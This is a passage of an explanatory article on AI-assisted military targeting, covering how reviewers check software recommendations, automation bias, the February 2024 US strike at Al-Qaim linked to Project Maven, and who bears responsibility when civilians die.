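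Software can also free time for difficult cases. In the calculation with 20 people and 1,000 recommendations, suppose the software correctly identifies 900 as easy and reviewers settle each of those in 20 seconds. That takes 18,000 of the 72,000 seconds and leaves nine minutes for each of the other 100. The average is still 72 seconds, but most of the time goes to the cases that need judgement. The benefit depends on accurate sorting, because reviewers would spend only 20 seconds on a difficult case marked as easy. It also depends on commanders leaving the saved time with the reviewers rather than using it to raise the number of targets.

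The argument is especially good for software that only raises objections. A program can check every proposed target against lists of hospitals and schools, without the lapses that fatigue causes in people. Before the strike on the Iranian school, the military reportedly missed a note that identified the building. Software could have shown that note to the person approving the strike. A warning could save a school, and a false one would usually only take up some time. But automation bias can still cause errors of omission, in which people fail to act because no alert appeared, so reviewers need to know that a target may be a school even if the software gives no warning.

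Software can apply rules more evenly than people do. The two officers who approved 90% and 40% of similar pickups can't both have been applying the right standard. A written rule, such as a requirement to see a weapon on the vehicle, would treat similar cases alike, and a lawyer could examine it beforehand. An average of past approvals would be just as consistent, but the lawyer would have no rule to examine. Software would also apply a bad rule consistently across every unit, so consistency helps only if someone has chosen the rule deliberately.

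Commanders and defence ministries say that people still make the targeting decisions. A person approved the target in the US-led exercise in Morocco, and the Israeli military says its analysts verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to review Lavender's targets are probably incorrect. They attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Setting those levels is a human decision with large consequences, but a commander who sets a level in advance has not weighed the evidence about each person the system later identifies.

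Armed forces could support their assurances about human judgement by running exercises with planted wrong recommendations. If the organisers hide 50 among 1,000 and officers refuse 45 of them, that is good evidence of judgement. If officers refuse only ten, they are mostly approving whatever the software recommends. The organisers would also have to count the valid targets that officers refused, since an officer who refused everything would catch all 50.

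### The strike at Al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, died in Al-Qaim in western Iraq. His brother told Airwars that a strike had hit a parked car metres from where he stood. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to find possible threats and that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets.

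In December 2024 the US military concluded that two civilian deaths "more likely than not" resulted from US action that day near Al-Qaim and the Syrian town of al-Mayadeen. It didn't specify in the finding where each death occurred. A letter to al-Rawi's brother the following month, signed by the US Air Force chief of staff, expressed condolences for his death but didn't explain it. The family says it received no compensation from the US military. Most local sources describe al-Rawi as a civilian, though Airwars notes that one listed him among a brigade's "martyrs".

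Nobody has established that a model contributed to this strike. When Airwars and The Independent asked, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The command then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. These answers are hard to reconcile. An investigation may find no sign of AI because nobody recorded its use, in which case the first answer provides little reassurance.

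If a model did contribute, responsibility would depend on what went wrong. The explanations below are hypothetical, and several could be true together.

| Possible cause | Record needed to establish it | Who would have to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector mistook an ordinary car for a military vehicle | Model version, score and the image on the screen | Those who tested and released the version; also the approving officer, if the image showed the mistake |
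| Outdated intelligence linked the car to a militia | Source and date of the report | Staff who maintained or failed to check the report |
| The car was a valid target, but al-Rawi was standing nearby | Estimate of civilian harm and the last video before impact | Those who made the estimate and approved the strike |
| Reviewers had too little time to find the error | Number of targets and time spent on each | The commander who set the pace |

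If al-Rawi was a bystander near a valid target, the detector may have worked perfectly. The failure would have been in estimating who was nearby or in deciding to accept the risk to him, and better vehicle recognition would not have saved him.

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when people and software share a task in a way that makes it unclear who is responsible for the result. The gap is smaller than it seems for the state, because the United States is answerable for what its armed forces do, whether the fault lay in the software's weights, the data or the human approval. It can investigate, apologise and pay compensation without deciding which contributed most.

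The gap is more serious for individuals. Criminal liability generally requires intent or some other blameworthy state of mind, so an honest mistake may leave nobody to prosecute, with or without software. It would often be unfair to blame only the officer who clicked "approve", who may have had 45 seconds and no access to the original footage. That officer's share of the responsibility should depend on how much time, evidence and power to refuse they had. The commander who set those conditions bears the rest, along with anyone who released a model despite known faults. Similarly, when procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to the organisation rather than to the operator's automation bias.

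Without records, this division of responsibility exists only in theory. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. A log could record the model version, its score, the evidence on the screen, the reviewer's name and how long the review took. The military could keep the log secret and still use it to tell a family whether software contributed to the harm.

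Engineers need the same log to correct the training data. The official finding on Al-Qaim came almost 11 months after the strike, by which time a detector retrained every month would have gone through about ten new versions. If the strike had entered the training data as a valid target, engineers could have removed that label only after someone connected the finding to the original record.
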